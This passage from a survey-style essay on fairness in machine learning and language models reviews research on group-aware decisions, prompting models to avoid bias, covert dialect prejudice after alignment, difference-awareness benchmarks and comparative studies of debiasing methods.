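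Wrong guesses do more damage in individual decisions. In the career-gap example, suppose the model has to guess each person's group and is right 80% of the time. Of the people with gaps whom it places in B, 68.6% would succeed, just above the cut-off, so the employer selects 92% of A and 90% of B. The 100 people from B whom it wrongly places in A are rejected. If the guesses are right only 70% of the time, that success rate falls to 67.6%, below the cut-off, so the model rejects everyone with a gap and awareness no longer has any benefit.

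### The objection from equal treatment

Many people object to using group membership because they think fairness means applying the same rule to everyone. Under the aware model in the career-gap example, the employer accepts a person from B and rejects a person from A with an identical résumé. Of the 100 people in A with gaps, 40 would have done the job well, but the employer rejects them because of how others in their group perform. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) extends the objection to disparate impact, arguing that it leads to "race-oriented policies and practices to rebalance outcomes along racial lines".

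Dwork and colleagues' work suggests the reply that identical résumés can be evidence of different things. The blind model also judges people by averages, and it rejects 350 capable people from B because a gap is a bad sign in A. In this example, nobody in A loses a job because of awareness, since the blind model had already rejected everybody with a gap. That would change if the number of vacancies were fixed, because more people would compete for them.

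This reply is strong when group membership improves the prediction and weaker when engineers use it only to equalise a rate. A lottery that turns away good payers in X so that the error rates match is hard to justify to the people it rejects. Hardt and colleagues answer that the company should bear the burden of an inaccurate score, but in the lottery much of that burden falls on X's good payers.

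Often the employer can avoid the dispute by finding out why group membership matters. If gaps for childcare are harmless and gaps after a dismissal aren't, it can ask every applicant the reason for the gap and apply one rule to all of them. This may well predict better than group membership, because it also helps people in group A who took time off for their children. Doctors did something similar when they removed race from the kidney equation and then added a second blood marker.

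Someone still has to compare results by group to discover that the blind model misreads career gaps. A strict version of the objection would forbid even this comparison if it led the employer to change its rule. Equal treatment would then make the employer keep a rule that is both less accurate and worse for group B, just because it noticed the problem by comparing groups.

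## Making language models aware of bias and of group differences

Engineers can leave clues to group membership in place and try to change how a language model acts on them. This kind of awareness is broader than using a separate cut-off for each group, because the model must also recognise stereotypes and tell when a group difference matters.

### Awareness or debiasing?

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argued for this approach in 2016, in a passage headed "Awareness is better than blindness". They described an AI system as perceiving the world and then acting on that perception. Debiasing an embedding changes the perception, which leaves the system with an incomplete picture. They thought engineers should change how it acts instead.

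One reason was that the same association can be harmful in a recruiter's software and useful to a historian. Views of what counts as prejudice also change over time and differ between cultures, and an edited embedding is hard to adapt to these differences. They accepted that debiasing "has its place", but thought its limits were important.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues suggested that AI might need something like people's explicit memory of rules. Children absorb associations from language, but adults also teach them rules, such as that prejudice is bad, and people can follow a rule even when it conflicts with an association. The researchers admitted that their idea didn't translate easily into an algorithm, and called for long-term research with cognitive scientists and ethicists.

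The historian Ben Schmidt replied four days later on the blog Sapping Attention, in *Language is biased. What should engineers do?* (2016). Schmidt praised their modesty about engineering social choices but thought it excused engineers too easily. Nobody needs a professional ethicist, Schmidt argued, to see that a job-recommendation engine should be debiased, and telling engineers to consult one before they change an embedding would in practice tell them to do nothing. Schmidt also offered a more charitable reading, in which engineers debias an embedding when they use it instead of when they publish it, but doubted that many would bother.

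Schmidt had the stronger practical argument in 2016 because engineers could already run Bolukbasi and colleagues' debiasing method, while awareness was only a research proposal. That changed once language models could follow written instructions.

### Telling a model not to discriminate

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Anthropic's models would avoid bias when asked to. The models ranged from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. Anthropic had trained them with human feedback, a kind of post-training that uses people's judgements of a model's answers. Each model answered the BBQ questions in three ways: with no instruction, with a request to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes, and with that request plus a prompt to reason first about how to do so.

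Ganguli and colleagues found that larger language models were more biased when given no instruction. Asking the largest model to avoid bias and to reason through its answer cut its bias score by 84%. The researchers never defined bias for the models, so the models must have relied on ideas of bias from their training. The ability to reduce bias on request appeared at 22 billion parameters, though *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) argues that smaller models have it too.

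The models could also follow different ideas of fairness. In one test, they filled in missing pronouns in sentences, such as one about a nurse whose shift was ending. With no instruction, the probability of a female pronoun correlated at about 0.5 with women's share of the occupation in the United States. Asking the largest model to avoid stereotypes brought the correlation to about 0, and asking it to match the statistics brought it close to 1. Ganguli and colleagues didn't say which was right. The choice is much the same as the one in image search between showing men and women equally and matching their shares of the workforce.

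A third test showed that an instruction to be unbiased, which doesn't specify how far to correct, can make a model overcorrect. The largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to admit a Black student to a law school course than an otherwise identical white student. With the instruction and reasoning, it was 7 points more likely to admit the Black student.

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, ran a wider test on Claude 2.0. They wrote 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa, and varied the person's age, race and gender to make 9,450 questions. Their discrimination score compares the log odds of a "yes" with those for a 60-year-old white man:

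$$\text{score}=\log\frac{p_{\text{group}}}{1-p_{\text{group}}}-\log\frac{p_{\text{baseline}}}{1-p_{\text{baseline}}}$$

If the baseline man has a 50% chance of a "yes", a score of 1 means the other person has a 73% chance. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and it disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race and non-binary gender were larger when the prompt stated the person's race and gender than when it only gave a name that suggested them.

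Telling the model that discrimination is illegal worked especially well, as did telling it to decide as if the person's protected characteristics had been removed. Each instruction reduced the average score to about 0.15, equivalent to 54% against a baseline of 50%. The new decisions still had a correlation of about 0.92 with the old ones, so the model wasn't simply giving everyone the same answer.

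The second instruction tells the model to ignore information that it still receives. This fits the 2016 proposal quite well, since it restricts the model's actions without changing what it perceives. But a rule in a prompt is fragile. Karvonen and Marks found that such instructions stopped working when hiring prompts included realistic company details. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) offers a possible reason. It examined models' behaviour and activations, and concluded that the models are not morally sensitive and don't use outside feedback effectively when correcting themselves.

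### Covert bias after alignment

Developers don't want to depend on users to write such instructions, so they train models to avoid bias by default. This is part of alignment, the post-training that makes a model behave as its developers intend. Alignment works well against open (explicit) bias, such as agreeing with an insulting statement about a named group. It is much less effective against covert (implicit) bias, which appears when nobody mentions the group or asks for an opinion of it.

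In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) used dialect to look for covert bias. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and a standard English version of each. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy". They put each tweet into a prompt such as "A person who says this tends to be" and recorded the probability of different adjectives as the next word. They found similar results when they compared tweets that weren't translations of each other.

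When the prompt named African Americans, GPT-4's top adjectives for them were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For speakers of African American English, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the 12 models tested, the covert stereotypes about speakers of the dialect were more negative than any psychologists had recorded among Americans since 1933.

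Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. The adjectives the models associated with African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). Those they associated with speakers of African American English went from −1.15 to −1.03, which isn't a statistically significant change. Larger models were better at predicting text in the dialect but showed more covert prejudice against its speakers.

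The stereotypes affected decisions too. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. No court would decide a case on one tweet, so these figures don't predict the outcomes of real trials, and the models are old. But a company that tested them only by naming racial groups would have missed the problem.

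Hofmann and colleagues suggest an explanation. Developers know about open racism, so they filter it from training data and train models not to produce it. Few people know about prejudice against dialects, and developers had taken no measures against it.

Word associations show a similar split. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024; journal version 2025), Bai and colleagues adapted the psychological test behind the embedding measure to prompts. The model pairs words for groups with other words instead of giving its opinion. GPT-4 looked unbiased on three standard benchmarks but still made stereotyped pairings. According to *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025), the test results also help predict models' decisions.

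### Aligned but blind

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, investigated why alignment leaves this gap. They compared Meta's Llama 3 70B before and after alignment. Both versions had the same pre-training, so any difference comes from what Meta did afterwards.

The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts in matched pairs. An implicit prompt asked the model to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". The matching explicit prompt asked how much the model agreed that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". Other prompts used good and bad traits, or phrases about guilt and innocence. An unbiased model should never agree with the explicit statements. In the implicit test, it should pair "black" with the negative word half the time, as it would by chance.

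| Llama 3 70B | Before alignment | After alignment | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit bias | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit bias | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Alignment nearly eliminated the explicit bias and made the implicit bias much worse. But when Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model chose the negative word for the Black name only 38.5% of the time, which is a lean in the opposite direction. When they stated that the words were colours, it chose the negative word for "black" 93.6% of the time, almost the same as with no explanation. So the aligned model seemed to treat "black" and "white" as colours.

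They tested this in the smaller Llama 3 8B with a method called activation patching. They saved the model's activations for "black" and "white" from an implicit prompt, then inserted them into a new prompt that asked whether a blank referred to race or colour. The "race blind score" is the average rise in the probability of "color" minus the average rise in the probability of "race":

$$r_{\text{blind}}=\Delta P_{\text{color}}-\Delta P_{\text{race}}$$

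The score was 0.188 for the aligned model and −0.022 for the unaligned one. With racial names, the aligned model's score was −0.345. The aligned model could therefore encode race when the context was clear but tended not to when the words were ambiguous. Sun and colleagues propose that the restraint a model learns during alignment takes effect only when the model encodes race.

If so, strengthening the information about race should reduce the bias. To test this, the researchers saved the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and substituted them for the original activations while the aligned 8B model processed the implicit prompts. Implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The edit worked best in the early layers and did little after layer 18.

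Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers used 431 examples, each pairing an ambiguous question about "black" and "white" with an answer about race. Training only the early layers on these examples reduced implicit bias from 97.3% to 42.3%, fairly close to the unbiased 50%. It also reduced explicit bias from 61.1% to 11.5%, and the share of biased answers on a set of BBQ questions about race from 46.5% to 26.4%. Training every layer cut explicit bias to 0.5%, but the model then failed to give a proper answer 16.8% of the time, compared with 3.7% when only the early layers were trained.

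These experiments are good evidence that encoding race changes the model's answers, but weaker evidence that alignment made the model more racist. If the model treats "black" as a colour, pairing it with a revolver may reflect the colour of guns, and English has long used black for guilt and evil. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial. That is a defensible standard for what users see, but it doesn't measure prejudice towards people. Part of the rise from 64.1% may also have occurred because the unaligned model answered somewhat at random, since its explicit score was close to chance. The study covers one pair of words in one family of models.

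### Why erasing race helped in one case and strengthening it in another

Karvonen and Marks reduced bias in hiring by moving information about race to a neutral midpoint, while Sun and colleagues reduced bias in a word test by adding such information. These results are compatible because the two tests require different things. Two identical résumés should get the same decision whatever the applicants' race, so a model that can't use race will give the right answer. In the word test, the model has to notice that a pairing could be a racial stereotype. Removing information about race there would leave the colour associations in place.

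The direction of the bias also differed. The hiring models favoured Black applicants, as did Claude 2.0, more strongly when the prompt stated race than when it implied it. The aligned Llama model leaned against the stereotype when given racial names. Stereotypes appeared when the only clue was a dialect or an ambiguous word. A plausible explanation is that alignment trains models to react to obvious signs of race, sometimes too strongly, but leaves their other associations mostly unchanged. Erasure would then remove an overreaction, while strengthening would trigger a missing reaction. This is a guess that combines results from different models and tasks, and it most needs testing on dialect.

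This suggests that engineers should try erasing information about a person's group when the right answer would stay the same if the group changed. A model that has to recognise a stereotype or an insult needs that information. Making a hiring model more aware of race could easily widen the gap between racial groups.

### When groups should get different answers

The right answer to some questions depends on the group. For example, US law requires men but not women to register for the military draft. Dwork and colleagues built awareness of groups into a rule for decisions, but most tests of language models reward equal treatment. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that a model that ignored every difference between groups could get a perfect score on 32 of them.

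Eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions measure what their creators call difference awareness. Each set has 1,000 questions where the answer should differ by group and 1,000 where it shouldn't. In the four descriptive sets, facts or law settle the answer, and in the four normative sets, the answer depends on values.

| Kind | Question, in short | Benchmark's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | A shop bans headwear at work. Which might it refuse to allow, a baseball cap or a hijab? | The cap, since US law protects religious dress |
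| Normative | Is it more harmful to assume that a man with a briefcase or a man in a wheelchair couldn't follow a discussion? | The man in the wheelchair |
| Normative | Should a Lakota tribal member or a white American avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume contest? | The white American |

A model can pick the first group, the second group, or neither. If the letters stand for the number of each answer, and the first group is the correct choice whenever the groups differ, the possible results are:

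| | First group | Second group | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups differ | A (correct) | B | C |
| Groups don't differ | D | E | F (correct) |

The two scores are

$$\text{DiffAware}=\frac{A}{A+B+C}\qquad \text{CtxtAware}=\frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

DiffAware is the share of real differences that the model gets right. CtxtAware, short for contextual awareness, falls when the model also reports differences that don't exist. If a model gets 600 of the 1,000 real differences right and reports a false difference in 200 of the other 1,000 questions, its DiffAware is 0.6 and its CtxtAware is 600 ÷ 800, or 0.75. A model that always picked the first group would have a perfect DiffAware of 1 but a CtxtAware of only 0.5, so neither score means much without the other. Random guessing gives a third on both.

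Wang and colleagues tested ten models. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on BBQ and on Tamkin and colleagues' test, but rarely above 0.75 on the new test. More capable models tended to have higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores.

Wang and colleagues tried four debiasing prompts, including ones from Ganguli and Tamkin, on three of the larger models, and DiffAware fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation would, when given a debiasing prompt, say that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware, so a general instruction in either direction trades one kind of mistake for the other.

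### Splitting the judgement into two steps

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models can often recognise these differences but default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K2.6, on the four normative sets. In their method, the model first decides only whether group membership is relevant to the question, then uses that decision to answer it.

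The two-step method had the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 pairings of a model with a question set. The alternatives were asking directly, asking again with debiasing prompts, explaining the two principles without splitting the task, and showing a pair of worked examples from the same set. The debiasing prompts did badly again. On questions about affirmative action, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 76.8% when asked directly but averaged 24.8% after three follow-up prompts, two of which asked for an unbiased answer while the third only repeated the question.

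The 28 wins count only the questions where the groups call for different answers. Accuracy over all the affirmative action questions is less impressive.

| Affirmative action questions | DiffAware, asked directly | DiffAware, two steps | Accuracy, asked directly | Accuracy, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 51.4% | 86.6% | 64.6% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.8% | 89.7% | 60.4% | 51.9% |
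| Kimi K2.6 | 29.2% | 80.9% | 62.0% | 66.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.8% | 79.1% | 55.2% | 71.0% |

A model that treated the groups differently every time could get at most half of these questions right, and eight of the ten models scored between 49% and 55%. In the first step, those eight judged group membership relevant at least 96% of the time. For them, the method mostly changed the default from treating groups the same to treating them differently.

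The two-step method did better on questions about which of two phrases is more harmful, where GLM-5.1's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 81.9% and Kimi K2.6's from 71.9% to 83.9%. Across all four sets, showing worked examples was slightly more accurate on average than the two-step method, but it had the advantage of using examples from the test itself.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the model's first decision with the correct one. On affirmative action, this raised GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy from 51.9% to 85.9%, so the first step was causing many of the errors. On the questions about harmful assumptions and phrases, even giving the models the wrong decision made little difference, which suggests that they mostly didn't use it. Part of the problem may be the wording of the first step, where the model has to choose between "liberty" and "difference", two principles from the philosopher John Rawls.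 Rawls's difference principle is about arranging inequalities to benefit the least advantaged, and it has little to do with questions such as who should wear a war bonnet.

### Whose answers count as correct

A model that scores high on the normative sets agrees with the people who wrote them. One question asks whether there should be an effort to recruit more university-level teachers who are Black, more who are white, or neither. The benchmark's answer is Black Americans, because they are under-represented in the job. Someone who thinks employers should never recruit by race would choose "neither" and get no credit, even if they knew the employment figures.

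Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people can contest the normative answers, advise against averaging the eight sets, and let users choose the ones that fit their values. They also note that US law has been moving towards equal treatment, citing the Supreme Court's ruling against Harvard's use of race in admissions, but argue that this doesn't necessarily prohibit algorithms that take account of group differences. A developer that trained a model towards the affirmative action answers might still have trouble selling it to US agencies under the 2025 executive order on "ideological neutrality".

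The descriptive sets are much easier to defend because their questions have factual answers. If women are over-represented in an occupation, a model that denies it is wrong, whatever anyone thinks should be done about it. Developers can reasonably train models to answer these questions accurately and treat the normative scores as a description of how their model behaves.

Sometimes a system can leave the choice to the user. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues pointed out that Google Translate turned two Turkish sentences with the same gender-neutral pronoun into "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". Wang and colleagues note that a translation tool can offer both "he" and "she" instead. The software then doesn't have to guess the doctor's sex, and its engineers don't have to remove associations from the model.

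## Experiments that compare the responses directly

Researchers usually test a new fix on data they chose themselves, which makes it hard to compare with other fixes. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, found 341 publications on reducing bias in classifiers alone. Far fewer studies test several fixes on the same data. They don't agree on which fix is best, but for decisions based on tabular data, reweighting and group cut-offs both do well for such simple methods.

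### Ten random splits

*A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) compared four fairness methods with ordinary classifiers. One method adjusted the inputs until their distributions matched across groups, two changed the training objective, and one trained a separate model for each group. Three of the five datasets covered income, credit and firefighter promotions, and the other two were versions of the COMPAS records. The researchers split each dataset at random ten times, training on two thirds and testing on the rest.

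No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset. The same method could also look much fairer on one split of the data into training and test sets than on another. The firefighter data has only 118 people, so each test used about 39 of them, and a single changed decision moved the results by 2.5 percentage points. If a paper reports only one split, its result may be due to chance.

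### Seventeen methods on eight tasks

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tested 17 methods on eight tasks from five datasets. They used seven kinds of model and repeated each test 50 times. The methods significantly narrowed the gap in selection rates in 59% of cases, but the gap in overall error rates in only 24%. Accuracy fell significantly in 66% of cases.

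A smaller gap doesn't prove that a method works, because making the model worse can also shrink the gap. For example, the lender approves 50% of group X and 20% of group Y, and is right about 80% of applicants in each. If it refused a random half of all applicants and kept its decisions for the rest, the approval rates would fall to 25% and 10%. The gap would halve, but accuracy would fall to 69.5%.

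Chen and colleagues therefore counted a method as successful only if it beat this kind of random replacement or improved both fairness and performance. Reweighting succeeded in 77% of cases, more than any other method, while the worst method succeeded in 13%. They suggest that reweighting does well because it doesn't change the inputs or labels and so adds no noise.

Reweighting had the top result in only 13% of scenarios, though, compared with 30% for Fairway, the overall leader. Fairway removes ambiguous training examples and then tunes the model for both fairness and performance. An engineer who can try only one method should probably pick reweighting, but it is better to test several on the actual task if possible.

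The ranking also depended heavily on the fairness measure. A method that re-encodes the data to obscure group membership had the best average rank for equalising selection rates and the worst for equalising overall error rates. Another method changes borderline decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group. A version tuned to equalise selection rates worsened both accuracy and the gap in selection rates in only 1.3% of cases, but it worsened both accuracy and fairness in 22.6% of cases when the fairness measure was based on true and false positive rates.

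### Unprocessing

Suppose model A is 82% accurate with a gap of 30 points between groups, and model B, trained with a fairness method, is 79% accurate with a gap of 5. Neither model is better on both measures. B's fairness method may be good at reducing the gap, or A may have a better score to start from.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, found a way to separate these:

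1. Train many models, with and without fairness methods.
2. "Unprocess" each one by choosing the group cut-offs that make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness.
3. Pick the model that is now the most accurate.
4. Choose new cut-offs for that model at every permitted size of gap, and compare it with all the original models.

If unprocessing raises B's accuracy to only 80%, A has the better score. Cut-offs that limit A's gap to 5 points should then do at least as well as B did before unprocessing.

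Cruz and Hardt trained over 11,000 models on six datasets. The main five came from a US census survey and had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each. On each dataset, they tried 20 pairings of a model type with a fairness method or with none, and trained 50 versions of each pairing. They measured fairness by equalized odds, which requires equal false positive and false negative rates, across four racial groups. On all five main datasets, adjusting the cut-offs of the single most accurate model matched or beat the accuracy of all 1,000 models at every size of gap in these error rates, within the margin of error. One of the stronger rival methods took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

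Group cut-offs do so well because a good score already contains nearly all the information in the data about the outcome, so the only decision left is where to set each group's cut-off. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that if a score is close to the best possible prediction, cut-offs on it are close to the best possible way to equalise error rates. On tabular data, models built from many decision trees probably come close to the best possible prediction.

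On three of the five census tasks, a model trained with a fairness method produced the most accurate score. The methods helped by improving the score, but cut-offs applied to that score then handled fairness better than the methods themselves did.

This result seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' study, where a method for equalized odds had the best result in only 4% of scenarios. That method randomly changes a model's final yes-or-no answers until the error rates match across groups. Cruz and Hardt set cut-offs on the score and could allow a small gap between groups, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

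Cruz and Hardt also had better data. They left out the COMPAS records because of serious data-collection problems. They also rejected a popular German credit dataset, which covers 1,000 people from 1973 to 1975. Both earlier comparisons had used this dataset to measure bias by sex, but its coding makes it impossible to recover each person's sex accurately.

This result doesn't cover images or text, and it assumes that the labels are right and that equal error rates are the goal. Where the law prohibits different cut-offs for different groups, as it probably does in US hiring, an employer can still reweight its training data.

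The size of a gap also depends on which groups the engineers compare. On the income task, the most accurate model had a gap of 38 points across four racial groups, but the gap was 16 points in a version with only Black and white people.

### Combining fixes

Bias can enter a system at several stages, so engineers may want several fixes. In *Cascaded Debiasing*, Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022) tested nine fixes separately and in 50 combinations on four datasets, all with logistic regression. On average, combinations gave fairer but less accurate results than single fixes. Adding another fix didn't always make the results fairer, but larger combinations were more likely to achieve both high fairness and good predictions. The COCO experiment also supports combining methods, since balancing the pictures worked best when gender was also removed from the model's internal encoding.

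Fixes can also interfere with each other. OpenAI had to reweight DALL·E 2's training data because its filter for offensive images had removed too many images of women. An employer that deletes everyone's group from its records can't reweight them by group afterwards. If a lender sets a lower cut-off for group Y, then retrains its model in a way that raises Y's scores, the old cut-off will overcorrect. Engineers should test the whole combination and reset the cut-offs last.

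### Levelling down

Levelling down means making groups more equal by making things worse for the better-off group, or for everyone, without helping the worst-off. The lender that refuses people at random is an example. It halves the gap between the groups, but it also halves the share of Y's good payers who get a loan, from 50% to 25%, and makes less accurate decisions in both groups.

Most fairness measures can't detect levelling down because they record only the difference between groups. Ghai and colleagues found that fixes can harm groups, especially the privileged one, and called for measures that show the effect on each group. Worst-group accuracy is one measure that levelling down can't improve, because making predictions worse for the better-off group doesn't make them more accurate for the worst-off group.

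Strict equality makes levelling down more likely. Cruz and Hardt point out that requiring exactly equal error rates can give every group but one less accurate decisions than the score allows, because a lottery decides some cases to equalize the rates. In their example, allowing a gap of 5 percentage points removed the need for a lottery. Allowing a small gap therefore seems much better than allowing none, unless the law requires exact equality.

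### Early tests on language models

*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) compared five fixes on four language models, including BERT and GPT-2. One of its tests, StereoSet, measures how often a model gives a stereotyped phrase a higher probability than one that contradicts the stereotype. The ideal score is 50%. The table shows the results of four of the fixes for gender bias in GPT-2, along with the model's perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better).

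| Fix | Stereotype score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 30.2 |
| More training on text with "he" and "she" swapped | 64.0% | 35.3 |
| Erasing gender with a series of classifiers | 60.2% | 42.5 |
| Subtracting a gender direction | 56.1% | 65.5 |
| Self-Debias | 60.8% | 31.9 |

Subtracting the gender direction gives the best bias score but worsens the model's perplexity. A model that chose at random would score a perfect 50%, so part of the improvement may come from damage to the model. Self-Debias prompts the model to produce discriminatory text, then makes the words it would have used less likely. Meade and colleagues judged it the strongest method because it helped fairly consistently across gender, race and religion and did little harm to the model.

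Two tests of the same fix could also disagree. Further training on text with religious terms swapped left GPT-2's religious stereotype score at about 63% on StereoSet, but lowered it from 62.9% to 51.4%, close to ideal, on CrowS-Pairs. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 examples about religion, so the drop could easily be noise.

### Prompts, training and internal edits

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, looked for side effects. They applied four fixes to ten models, aiming each time at one of four biases (gender, race, religion or profession), and then measured all four. Their overall score combines *L*, the percentage of cases where the model prefers a sensible sentence to an irrelevant one, with the stereotype score *S*:

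$$\text{score}=L\times\frac{\min(S,\,100-S)}{50}$$

A model with *L* = 90 and *S* = 60 scores 72. If a fix brings *S* to a perfect 50 but lowers *L* to 70, the score falls to 70.

The fixes significantly improved this score for the targeted bias in only 20.6% of experiments. They significantly worsened the score for the other biases in 31.5% of checks. A developer who fixes gender bias and then racial bias could therefore lose some of the improvement on gender bias.

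Editing the model's weights lowered the stereotype score for the targeted bias in 72.5% of runs, compared with 45% for prompts and 35% to 42.5% for two methods that edit activations. A fix that changed scores at random would succeed about half the time, so prompts and both activation edits did poorly. But the weight edit had an advantage because the researchers trained it on examples from StereoSet, the same test they used to measure the scores. Most of the ten models also hadn't been trained to follow instructions, which makes this a poor test of prompts.

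Prompts did much better in *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025), which measured seven chat models' answers rather than the probabilities of ready-made sentences. One test used ambiguous questions from BBQ and the other used five-turn conversations. The table shows the percentage of answers classed as free of bias for two of the models.

| Fix | Llama 3.1 8B, BBQ | Llama 3.1 8B, conversation | Qwen2.5 7B, BBQ | Qwen2.5 7B, conversation |
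|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 76.8 | 44.3 | 58.8 |
| Prompt: warn about bias | 52.6 | 89.2 | 46.7 | 94.2 |
| Prompt: rewrite the question first | 95.5 | 78.8 | 80.7 | 66.7 |
| Prompt: reason step by step to avoid bias | 82.8 | 94.4 | 87.2 | 95.2 |
| Fine-tuning on unbiased answers | 52.1 | 82.1 | 44.4 | 65.7 |
| Fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers | 58.6 | 82.5 | 43.4 | 59.6 |
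| Subtracting a "bias" change from the weights | 82.8 | 80.6 | 64.6 | 63.8 |

Step-by-step reasoning was the most reliable fix. Rewriting the question worked well for short BBQ items but much less well for long conversations, where it sometimes changed the question's meaning. Editing the models' weights worked well on BBQ but damaged the models. Llama's accuracy on a test of everyday cause and effect fell from 94% to 60%.

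The BBQ results probably make prompts look more effective than they are. Xu and colleagues told the models to choose one of two people, so random guessing would score about 50%. They used only ambiguous questions, so a model that refused every one would score 100%. Forced choices also distorted some of the résumé audits. Xu and colleagues tested the models' general abilities after training and editing, but not when the models were given the prompts.

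Neither of these newer studies tested data balancing, so Meade and colleagues' results on much older models are still useful evidence of how it compares.

### From the benchmark to the job

Good results for reasoning on a benchmark don't carry over reliably to hiring. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) separately tested asking models to explain their reasoning and adding a statement in favour of diversity. Neither consistently produced less bias than the ordinary prompt. In their test of anonymised résumés, Tan and colleagues found that asking for a rationale slightly widened the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups, from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points, when models compared résumés directly. Xu and colleagues' test used a different instruction, which told models to reason in order to avoid bias. Small differences in wording like this may matter a lot,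 and *DeFrame* (2026) criticises existing methods for often overlooking how sensitive models are to them.

Internal edits can also rank differently depending on what researchers measure. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) compared four ways of switching the gender encoded in Llama 2 7B. Adding a gender direction to the activations made the model prefer the requested gender 92.6% of the time, but it also raised recovery of the original gender from 78.1% to 99.3%. Two of the other edits also made the original gender easier to recover. The paper's own method switched the preference 99.2% of the time and lowered recovery of the original gender to 63.3%, but the model's accuracy at identifying professions fell by 6.7 percentage points.
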